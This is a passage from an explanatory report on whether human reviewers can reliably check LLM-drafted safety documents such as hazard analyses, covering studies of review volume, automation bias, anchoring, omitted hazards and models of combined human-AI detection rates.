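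The students scored about 8% higher without ChatGPT, although the uncertainty ranges overlap, and they took about as long either way. Those who started without ChatGPT also improved more between the two sessions, by about 12% compared with 7%.

These scores are not detection rates. They are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a human inspector, recall is the detection rate. An F1 score of 0.6 could come from an inspector who finds 45% of the smells and whose flags are correct 90% of the time, or from one who finds 90% and whose flags are correct 45% of the time. The difference would matter greatly in a safety argument, because the first inspector misses 55% of the smells and the second misses 10%.

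Students who took longer also scored lower, but they set their own pace, and those who found the task hard may have needed more time. The result therefore doesn't show that slower reading finds fewer errors, or what would happen if a manager halved the time available to the same person.

Students inspecting video game requirements are a weak guide to experienced engineers working on brakes, so the 8% figure shouldn't be used in calculations. The direction of the result matters more. Adding the tool made the combined result slightly worse, probably in part because the students deferred to its output. This counts against the defence that engineers review as thoroughly as before and an AI reviewer only adds findings.

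The smells in this experiment were also in documents that people had prepared, whereas the review assumption for a drafting assistant concerns model-generated text. Few studies examine how well people review such text. In the slides for their NASA report *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) write that "Supervision is a different task; we don't know how well humans do it". For code, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly says that existing research covers review activity and outcomes but offers limited insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes.

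### What happens when the volume rises

The evidence is better on how much review people do as AI output grows. It comes from commercial software, where engineers submit each change as a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues can examine before it is merged into the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

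| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull requests (relative volume)** | 1 | 3.1 |
| **People reviewing (relative number)** | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Pull requests with any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **Pull requests with a written human comment** | 39% | 21% |
| **Pull requests with human approval but no comment** | about 50% | about 50% |
| **Pull requests with an automated AI review** | about 19% | about 84% |

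The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests tripled. Of every 100 pull requests before, 11 had no human review. Afterwards, there were 310 for every 100 before, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number of reviewers also grew by half, so the number per reviewer barely changed. He and colleagues found the same pattern in individual records. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

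Approvals without comment don't prove that reviewers stopped paying attention, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and find nothing wrong. But they are what we would expect if each person could do only a fairly fixed amount of careful review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

Coverage also limits the overall detection rate. If reviewers find 70% of the errors in the changes they examine, and errors are equally common in the changes they don't, they find 62% of all errors at 89% coverage and 48% at 68% coverage.

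The company's quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and AI-authored changes did not seem to lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. The lost human review may not have been finding much, or the AI reviewers may have found the same problems, but the data can't settle this. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, since their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. These measures would be even weaker for safety work, because a hazard that engineers wrongly ruled out could stay in the analysis for years without anyone reversing a change.

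Open-source projects show even less recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects, of which 12,975 had a recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 7,625 of these, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed the other 4,034. People therefore left a recorded review on about 16% of all the pull requests, although the paper notes that maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment.

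AI-written code does not seem to be quicker to review, either. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that this figure is based on 278,790 review conversations. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, after adjusting for size. That time includes waiting, so it can't be converted directly into hours of work.

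Unlike these projects, a team with a TCL1 rating based on human review has promised a safety assessor that a person will examine every output. It therefore can't handle more output by accepting a third of it unread.

### A thousand statements

In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant generates 1,000 statements for a hazard analysis, and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. The reviewer spends three minutes on each statement, 50 hours in total, and finds 35 of the errors (70%) but misses the other 15.

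Both percentages are assumptions. The 5% lies between the two error rates that the STPA graders reported, and a team would have to measure its own reviewers to replace the 70%. If the error rate were 10%, the same reviewer would miss 30 errors.

Now suppose that the assistant generates 2,000 statements and the reviewer still has 50 hours, or a minute and a half per statement. There are now 100 errors. If the detection rate somehow stayed at 70%, 30 would remain, but it will probably fall. A simple model of searching assumes that each minute of reading finds the same fraction of the errors still present, so the detection rate after *t* minutes is

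d = 1 − e^(−kt)

where *k* describes how efficient the reviewer is. If three minutes leave 30% of the errors, then a minute and a half leaves the square root of 0.3, or about 55%. The detection rate drops to 45%. A more pessimistic assumption is that the reviewer finds the same 35 errors as before, however much there is to read.

| Case | Statements | Errors | Detection rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
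| **Original volume** | 1,000 | 50 | 70% | 15 |
| **Double volume, same detection rate** | 2,000 | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| **Double volume, search model** | 2,000 | 100 | 45% | 55 |
| **Double volume, same number found** | 2,000 | 100 | 35% | 65 |

In the search model, doubling the number of statements reviewed in the same hours more than triples the number of errors left. Getting back to 15 errors would require a detection rate of 85%, or about 4.7 minutes per statement and 158 hours in total. The model also overstates what reviewers can find, because it assumes that anyone who reads for long enough will find every error. Some errors can't be detected from the text alone, and a hazard the assistant left out isn't among the statements being reviewed.

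Because TD1 requires "high" confidence but sets no number, a team could write the same sentence in its classification report whether reviewers find 70% or 35% of the errors. The team could reasonably argue that later checks will catch some of the 15 errors, but it would need to know how many and which ones. Severity also matters, because 15 clumsy descriptions are less of a problem than one wrong statement about when the brakes release.

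Better models could improve these results more than better reviewers could. If only 0.5% of the statements were wrong, a set of 1,000 would contain five errors before review, fewer than the 15 that survived review in the original case. This is a fair argument for using a good model, but the safety case would then depend on the model's error rate, and the team turned to human review to avoid having to prove that rate. By the rule of thumb used earlier, to support a claimed rate of 0.5%, someone who would notice any error would have to check about 600 representative statements and find none.

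### The cost objection

Safety documents are expensive, which is much of the appeal of generating them with AI. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, and a large one can take months to produce. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reading 500 pages at five minutes a page takes about 42 hours, not including the supporting documents.

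Graydon and Lehman, who work on safety-critical aircraft systems at NASA, doubt that LLMs would save much of this cost. They surveyed 14 works on using LLMs for assurance arguments, the structured reasoning inside a safety case. Some proposed having a model write parts of the argument, and others proposed having it look for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. Twelve of the works aimed to improve effectiveness and six aimed to reduce cost, but only eight described a study of whether the proposal worked.

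Those studies mostly tested a model's knowledge of the notation or its ability to reproduce what people had already written. In one, an LLM looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and its answers completely matched more than half of the human ones. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples were small, academic and published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating its training data. They conclude that the studies do not show that LLMs are effective for full safety arguments in any field.

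They argue that thinking is the hard part of writing a safety argument and that a tool cannot automate it, and they ask how much a team can save "by automating away some typing". A reviewer who checks a generated argument properly has to work out what could go wrong with the system, which is most of what the author would have done.

The time saved depends heavily on whether the reviewer has to do the engineer's thinking, as some invented figures show. Suppose an engineer takes ten minutes to write a statement by hand, eight thinking and two typing, and a colleague takes three to review it. A thousand statements then take about 217 hours. With the assistant, suppose instructions and corrections take one minute per statement. If review still takes three minutes, the total is about 67 hours, a saving of 150. If the reviewer also has to do the eight minutes of thinking, the total is 200 hours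 and the saving is only 17. Most of the apparent saving therefore comes from skipping thinking that someone must do for the safety claim to hold.

Companies that sell such tools take a more optimistic view. Kirilenko (2025), chief product officer of Parasoft, which makes software testing tools, accepts much of the NASA argument in *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development*. He agrees that engineers must revalidate every generated line, and he advises teams to reconsider a tool that saves ten hours of sorting through results but adds ten hours of oversight. He still believes the time savings are "very real", but gives no trial data. His example is a model that condenses a 50,000-line analysis report into ten defect patterns in 45 seconds. That time doesn't include checking that the summary left out nothing important, which is the work that the objection about oversight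 time concerns.

A stronger reply is that developers in randomised trials cited by He and colleagues completed tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. They also cite a study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI, and a public-sector study that found no significant change. They cautiously estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers at the company produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests as they would have without it. So AI saves time writing code in at least some settings, and a safety team would be wrong to dismiss those savings.

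They are harder to apply to a TCL1 argument for a drafted hazard analysis, which has no compiler or tests to catch errors the reader misses. The company also became more productive while human review became less common and less thorough. He and colleagues write that it kept pace "by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster". A safety team can't claim both the full productivity gain from such a company and the detection rate of a thorough review.

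Generated drafts may still save time on statements that are tedious to write but quick to verify, such as a table entry that an engineer can compare with a single drawing, because the reviewer has little thinking to repeat. They could also be compared with other aids. Graydon and Lehman suggest that giving engineers checklists of common defeaters, or patterns for good arguments, might achieve some of what an LLM offers. To find out which method is fastest for a particular task, a trial would have to measure the total hours, including review, that each takes to reach the same number of remaining errors.

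## Why do reviewers accept generated content that is wrong?

A reviewer can read a false statement, know enough to reject it, and still approve it. Accepting or acting on wrong output is an error of commission, whereas missing a problem because the tool did not raise it is an error of omission. If an AI assistant drafts a hazard analysis for a braking system and falsely states that losing the wheel speed signal has no effect on braking, a reviewer who approves that statement makes an error of commission. If the draft never mentions the signal and the reviewer fails to notice, that is an error of omission.

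Reviewers may accept wrong content because of complacency or automation bias. Complacency is a lapse in attention that occurs when a long run of correct results leads people to monitor the tool less than they should. A complacent reviewer may approve a draft without opening the wiring diagram. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the tool's output instead of checking it. A reviewer with this bias may accept the draft even after seeing that the diagram disagrees with it, because they assume they have misread the diagram.

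Research on the subject began in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with a simulated flight task, in which some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed more of the events that the aid did not flag than people who had no aid. They also followed wrong advice from the aid when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

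### How a wrong statement gets approved

A reviewer cannot examine a thousand statements equally closely, and the tool's output influences where they concentrate. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, to review small programs containing deliberate defects. In some reviews, the developers started from a list of comments by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of the issues on the list and looked mostly at the lines it pointed to. They reported more minor problems than when working unaided, but not a greater number of serious ones.

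ChatGPT has improved since then, but better comments might not change where people look. In a third version of the task, the researchers supplied comments covering every deliberate defect, and the developers again concentrated on the places the comments mentioned.

False alarms can also use up reviewers' attention. One developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described being "flooded with false positives" and then missing real issues, because people start to ignore the feedback. Distrust of a tool, like over-trust, can therefore leave findings unread. This is a particular risk for a tool like NVIDIA's, whose developers accept extra false alarms so that it misses fewer defects.

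Rejecting a statement usually takes more work than accepting it, because the reviewer has to work out what is wrong and often what would be right. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one.

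Participants who had to enter the right figure for each one they rejected made fewer rejections and let more wrong figures through, though the effect was small. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but the difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Accuracy also gives both mistakes equal weight, which is unsuitable for a safety review because rejecting a correct statement wastes some time, while accepting a false one can leave a hazard in the product. Many review forms similarly make rejecting more work than accepting, because they require a written reason for each objection and only a tick for each approval.

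Reviewers approve a document more readily when it is fluently written. When a person wrote the document, it is reasonable to take careful writing as a sign of a careful engineer. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes a large software organisation where people's trust in a design document used to depend on who wrote it and how old it was. The organisation then introduced an AI agent that drafts these documents from templates and a catalogue of approved names. Average scores for qualities such as completeness and consistency rose from 58% to 89%, partly because of the templates and catalogue. The scores also varied less, with the standard deviation falling from 19.2 points to 3.8.

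The generated documents all look about equally good, so readers can no longer use a document's appearance to judge whether its design is sound. The scale used to rate the documents didn't measure soundness. One of the 13 practitioners whom Klatt and colleagues interviewed warned that polished output may lead reviewers to skip the review, but this is one person's opinion. The practitioners knew that review was needed, and 11 of them rejected agent output that no human had checked.

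Even a reviewer who does stop to think may not think freely, because of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first answer one sees. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. A simple model of how people combine the two numbers is

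final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI estimate

where *w* is the weight they give to the AI. Across the 560 estimates made with AI, the participants gave their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44, which is close to splitting the difference. This is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, but the AI was highly accurate on only about half of the images. People moved towards its estimate even when it was worse than their own, though by less.

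Reviewers who move their estimate partway toward the AI's can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a type of DNA test. A pathologist who would have said 20% and sees an AI estimate of 40% may settle on 30%, which is above the threshold. In 38 of the 560 cases, or about 7%, a participant who had been right changed to a wrong answer that agreed with the AI. In another 29 cases, the AI led someone to correct a mistake.

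The 7% is a share of all estimates, including the many where the AI was right and could not have misled anybody. The share must have been higher among the cases that test a reviewer, where the person was right and the AI wrong. However, nobody repeated the task without AI, and people's estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal anyway, so some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI.

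These pathologists had formed their own view at least once. Someone who opens a generated hazard analysis usually has not, so the draft is both the starting point and the suggestion. If the draft rates a failure as S1 (light to moderate injuries) on the ISO 26262 severity scale, the reviewer may debate whether it should be S2 and never consider S3, which covers fatal injuries. Later work then builds on the approved mistakes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a developer who approves a wrong link between a code change and a reported problem. The wrong link produces a misleading summary of the change, which the system then uses to choose a reviewer with the wrong expertise.

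Safety documents usually need several signatures, but each reviewer may spend less time checking because they know somebody else is also checking. If two reviewers work independently and each finds 70% of the errors, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If each spends half as long, the search model used earlier gives each a detection rate of 45%, and together they miss 0.55 × 0.55, or 30%, the same share that one reviewer spending the full time would miss alone.

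The independence of two reviewers is also doubtful when both start from the same draft. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who corrected machine suggestions made more systematic errors than people who worked from scratch, and warn that agreement between several such people can make the result look better than it is. It is harder to say how much less carefully engineers check when others also sign, because Tufano and colleagues, Beck and colleagues, and Rosbach and colleagues all tested people who worked alone.

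### An experiment with programmers

Of the kinds of generated content that researchers have tested in this way, assertions are probably the closest to requirements. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result does not meet a stated condition. Like a requirement, it is a short, precise claim about what something should do. Some researchers have proposed that developers review generated assertions instead of reading all the generated code.

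In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, a series of short functions. Each function came with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. Participants could assume that the function was correct and had to decide whether the assertion described it correctly. About half of the assertions were wrong.

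The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, so they accepted about half of the errors. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so it would not have helped a manager decide which approvals to trust.

One of the functions returns the values that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion for it fails if a shared value appears twice in the first list. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two 1s. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it. About a dozen people judged each version, so these percentages are rough.

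The researchers asked another ten programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each, to find out how people had reasoned. Many compared the assertion piece by piece with the description of the function. This works well when a piece is missing, but less well when every piece is there and one is subtly wrong. Likewise, a reviewer who compares a draft requirement phrase by phrase with the customer's request would notice a missing time limit more readily than a time limit that applies in the wrong driving mode.

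Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements and got 7 of those wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. In the main experiment, people who caught a wrong assertion had spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one.

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 statements were wrong, and the reviewer was assumed to find 35 of them. At the rates from this experiment, the reviewer would find about 25 and accept the other 25. About 3.5% of the accepted statements would be wrong, compared with 5% before the review, so approval would be rather weak evidence that a statement was true. The reviewer would also reject about 248 correct statements, roughly ten for every error found.

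Real reviewers might do better, because they would have more than two minutes per item and could ask colleagues. They might also do worse, because they would expect errors in one statement out of 20 rather than one in two, and so might not look as hard.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this was automation bias. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be inclined to accept AI-generated text, or that finding a flaw in logic may be harder than confirming that it is sound. The experiment had no group judging human-written assertions, which could have helped separate the two explanations. For one function the pattern was reversed, with 82% of participants rejecting the wrong assertion and only 18% accepting the right one, which a general habit of accepting can't explain. A safety argument has to allow for the missed errors whatever their cause, but the remedy depends on the cause,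 because warning people about over-trust won't help them with logic they find too hard to follow.

### What explanations do

Before running their experiment, Kaufman and colleagues registered the prediction that reviewers would catch more errors if the tool explained each statement. They showed some of the assertions with a comment in plain English. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, some left out a condition, some added one, and some did both.

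Contrary to the prediction, even comments that matched exactly did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no comment, whether the assertion was correct or wrong. The comments also took time to read, with participants spending about 115 seconds on an assertion with an exact comment and 94 seconds on one without.

Participants who saw a comment that left out a condition judged 54% of the assertions correctly, compared with 63% for those who saw no comment. That difference could be chance, but accuracy was also significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Yet people were more confident with an incomplete comment than with none, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. One possible reason is that a reader checks the comment against the description of the function, finds that everything in it is true, and assumes the assertion is correct too, without checking the part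 that the comment left out.

An engineer reviewing a generated hazard analysis may read "the backup sensor covers this failure", remember that there is a backup sensor, and move on without asking whether the same power supply feeds both sensors.

Other kinds of explanation have a mixed record. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 studies of systems that give reasons or evidence for their recommendations. Showing users the evidence against a recommendation led them to consider it for longer in some studies, but only added to their mental workload in others. Some researchers found that a summary of the model's training data and known biases reduced automation bias, while others found no effect. A team whose tool explains its output therefore can't assume a higher detection rate unless it shows that reviewers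 catch more wrong statements with that kind of explanation than without it.

### Time pressure, experience and training

Rosbach and colleagues gave participants only ten seconds per image for half of the images. Under the countdown, the average weight that participants gave to the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a slightly different measure from the one above. They abandoned correct answers equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases each. When they did, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases and so much variation among them, this difference could easily be chance. A countdown is also an imperfect imitation of a busy office, where the pressure comes from the number of documents waiting.

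Having more time doesn't guarantee a better review either, and it helps little if the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. In the greenhouse gas experiment, the time people took had almost no simple correlation with their accuracy. Once Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors, slower participants were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, but they also rejected more correct ones. This only partly supports the search model, in which every extra minute of reading finds more errors.

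The type of error made a larger difference. Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of the errors they could find only by applying the rules on which emissions count. Everyone had worked through a short tutorial on these rules, which also appeared at the bottom of every screen. So brief training and a reference sheet were not enough for participants to catch most of these errors. This result is weak evidence about longer professional training, and Rosbach and colleagues, who recommend training users, did not test it.

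The evidence on experience conflicts. Among the pathology staff, each step up a four-step scale of professional experience was associated with a drop of 0.06 in the weight given to the AI, which implies a difference of 0.18 between people with less than 5 years of experience and people with more than 15. But only two of the 28 participants had less than 5 years. An expert who gives the AI less weight may also ignore good advice along with bad. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that general experience, Python skill, practice writing assertions or LLM use made programmers more accurate.

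Reviewers' attitudes to AI may matter more. Beck and colleagues surveyed the 1,230 participants about their views of AI and automation a week before the task. The sceptics accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways that also make them better at the task. Even so, a company's most enthusiastic AI users may be the wrong people to choose as reviewers.

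In the same experiment, neither a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants nor whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong had a clear effect on over-trust. Participants who had seen three errors in a row were no more careful with the next seven figures. But ten tables are too few to show how people behave after months with a tool that is nearly always right, and complacency would take that long to develop.

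### Do these results apply to safety engineers?

Professionals probably do better than these experiments suggest. Among the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not, and the effect was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. A plausible explanation is that someone with no knowledge of emissions reporting and nothing at stake may reasonably assume that the computer is more likely to be right, while a brake engineer with 20 years' experience can compare the draft with what they already know.

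However, a count of studies doesn't show how large the effects were, and even the studies of experts had conflicting results. The pathologists worked on a routine task from their own field and still moved towards the AI's estimates. This helped them on average. Without the countdown, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had the AI. An average can improve even when some correct answers become wrong, so a safety argument has to account for those cases separately.

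Several findings from software also suggest that professionals don't simply defer to AI. When Tufano and colleagues gave developers comments that covered every defect planted in the code, the developers saved no time, because they still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Tang and colleagues in which people who were told that code was AI-generated checked it more and repaired it better, but with more mental effort. In another study, cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, developers eventually kept only 52% of the AI suggestions they received.

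That last figure is less reassuring for hazard analyses. No failed test prompts the engineer to reconsider, so the initial acceptance is more likely to be final. Reviewers also seldom learn which analyses they wrongly approved, so it is hard for them to improve with practice.

A team also cannot rely on its engineers' own account of how careful they are. Most of the software engineers surveyed for *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) reported some caution about using LLM output directly, but many also said they routinely turn to LLMs first. Caution and routine use are compatible, but the programmers who judged assertions were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

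The reassuring findings about experts apply best when engineers review systems they know well. A brake specialist checking a draft about a hydraulic system they have worked on for years is in much the same position as the experts who showed little or no automation bias. If the draft concerns a new camera system that uses a neural network, the same specialist is closer to the online participants. A classification report that only says "reviewed by a competent engineer" doesn't show which case applies, because the job title and review form are identical in both.

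Detection also depends on the kind of error. Safety engineers would surely catch more than 31% of conceptual errors in their own field, since they know the rules that the online participants had only just read. But conceptual errors probably also make up a larger share of the mistakes in a generated hazard analysis, because LLMs rarely mistype digits. The two measured detection rates for errors that take reasoning to find, 31% and 49%, come from people who were not safety engineers, and neither is a fair estimate for a particular team. Both are still far below the 90% that a word like "high" might suggest, and a team that believes its reviewers reach that level would need to test them on drafts with known errors.

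## Can a reviewer notice what the tool left out?

A draft hazard analysis for an electric parking brake might list 40 correct hazards but leave out the one in which the brake releases on a slope while the driver is unloading the boot. A reviewer who checks each row against the design will correctly approve all 40. No row covers the missing hazard, so the reviewer has to think of it themselves.

Reviewers also can't tell when they have found every hazard, because there is no definitive list to check against. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, attributes this partly to context. An unexpected arm movement by a robot is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of somebody with dementia. Experienced engineers also draw different but valid fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes)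 for the same system. Nobody can confirm that a list of hazards is complete before the product is in use, because some failures are discovered only through accidents years later.

Researchers can create an answer key by narrowing the question. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from hazard analyses in the car industry, all concerning a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. They gave nine current LLMs the driving situation from each test case and asked them to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. Another LLM, whose scores agreed well with certified engineers' scores, compared the answers with the originals. When the request included three worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. The best score for the chain of events was only 0.2. Wu and colleagues trace the main failures to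 details of the situation that the models left out.

Those are omissions within an answer. The benchmark can't show whether a model would have identified the unwanted drive force or the driving situation on its own, because the engineers supplied both. The two engineers who reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of the annotations, but this isn't evidence that the set of cases was complete.

The tool can also lose a hazard after listing it. Under ISO 26262, a rating of QM means that ordinary quality management is enough and the hazard needs no ASIL. The models wrongly gave this rating to 14.9% of the cases that needed ASIL A, B or C, and to 41.0% when they were asked to write out their reasoning first. The reviewer can still see the rating and dispute it.

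### Incomplete lists look complete

A tool can leave things out because the request was too narrow. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four LLMs 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding. The models mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and in nearly every case when asked for all significant findings. The effect was weaker in a set of driving scenarios, and it ranged from minimal to complete across all seven models Shin tested.

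An engineer who asks for the hazards of a brake pump may therefore not be told about a wiring hazard that the same model would have reported if asked a broader question. In a smaller test of 24 scenarios, a separate open-ended request for anything missing recovered every omitted finding. This extra request takes little effort, but it can only recover what the model is able to report.

People can also miss problems that fall outside the question they are trying to answer. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity because they were trying to determine whether the patient had melanoma. A reviewer asked to check a draft also has a narrow question to answer, and so may miss what the draft leaves out.

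The classic experiment on incomplete safety documents is *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car won't start. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, plus a branch for all other problems. Some people saw a pruned tree with three of the six main branches missing. Everyone estimated what percentage of starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

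If people had noticed the gap, they would have moved the share of the missing branches into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results for students and for professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience:

| | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch** | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
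| **Students, no battery, fuel or engine branch** | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| **Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch** | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students had presumably all heard of ignition trouble, but when the ignition branch was missing, they assigned most of its share of the failures to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start.

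Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, which seems a little harsh. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students, although the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people with more knowledge of the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. So expertise helps, but an expert can still mistake an incomplete tree for a nearly complete one.

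Participants in the experiment estimated proportions and didn't have to name the missing branches, so a reviewer explicitly told to look for gaps might do better. How much that instruction helps would depend on why people make the error. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether people fail to think of the missing causes, are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the tree because it looks authoritative. Telling reviewers to look for gaps would help with misplaced trust, but it would do less for someone who can't think of the missing causes.

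### The competence shadow

Siddique's theory covers the case where an AI writes the incomplete list and a safety engineer reads it. The "competence shadow" is the way the AI's draft narrows the engineer's own thinking. The theory divides safety competence into domain knowledge, knowledge of the standards, operational experience, understanding of the context, and judgement. LLMs are strongest on the standards and weaker on the parts that engineers learn by seeing how their predictions turn out. Their drafts therefore tend to have gaps in those areas, and a reviewer who follows the draft misses the same things.

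Four mechanisms produce the shadow. Siddique gives each a factor between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the mechanism does no harm:

| Mechanism | What happens to the engineer | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope framing** | The draft's categories make hazards outside them harder to think of | α = 0.8 |
| **Attention allocation** | Checking the listed hazards takes 70% of the effort, leaving 30% for new ones | β = 0.3 |
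| **Confidence asymmetry** | The engineer drops 30% of their own findings because the AI didn't have them | η = 0.7 |
| **Time compression** | Managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the time for analysis by 40% | γ = 0.6 |

In the paper's example of a care robot, an AI that has learned from general robotics literature groups the hazards under mechanical failure and collision. An engineer working through those headings will readily add another kind of collision. They are less likely to ask what happens when a confused resident tries to help the robot carry a tray. If they do, they may dismiss the hazard as far-fetched because a long and competent list includes nothing like it.

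The theory then compares four ways of dividing the work. Let *h* be the share of all safety-critical issues that one person finds working alone, *a* the share that the AI finds alone, and *Q* the share included in the final analysis. Let *n* be the number of people. The worked example uses *h* = 0.85 and *a* = 0.65.

**AI first.** The AI drafts the analysis, and people read it before adding anything. Siddique calls this serial dependency and considers it the default in practice. All four mechanisms apply:

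Q = a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − α × β × η × γ × h)^n]

Reviewers can add only the issues the AI missed, and each reviewer finds a given missed issue with probability α × β × η × γ × *h*. In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 0.086. With one reviewer, *Q* = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68. The reviewer would have found 85% of the issues alone, but adds only three percentage points to the AI's 65%.

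**Independent analyses.** The people and the AI each produce an analysis without seeing the others' work, and a lead analyst merges them:

Q = 1 − ρ × s − (1 − ρ) × (1 − h)^n × (1 − a)

Here ρ is the degree to which the analyses share weaknesses, and *s* is the probability that a shared weakness hides an issue from all of them. With ρ = 0.3, *s* = 0.4 and three people, *Q* = 0.88.

**AI for auxiliary tasks only.** People do all the safety reasoning, and the AI handles formatting, templates and cross-references to the standards:

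Q = h × (1 − ε × δ)

The danger is that engineers inadvertently leave some real reasoning to the AI, for instance when it fills in a template and chooses the failure categories. This happens with probability ε and affects a fraction δ of issues. With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.5, *Q* = 0.84.

**Human first.** An engineer completes an analysis alone, then asks the AI for gaps:

Q = h + (1 − h) × c × (1 − r) × a

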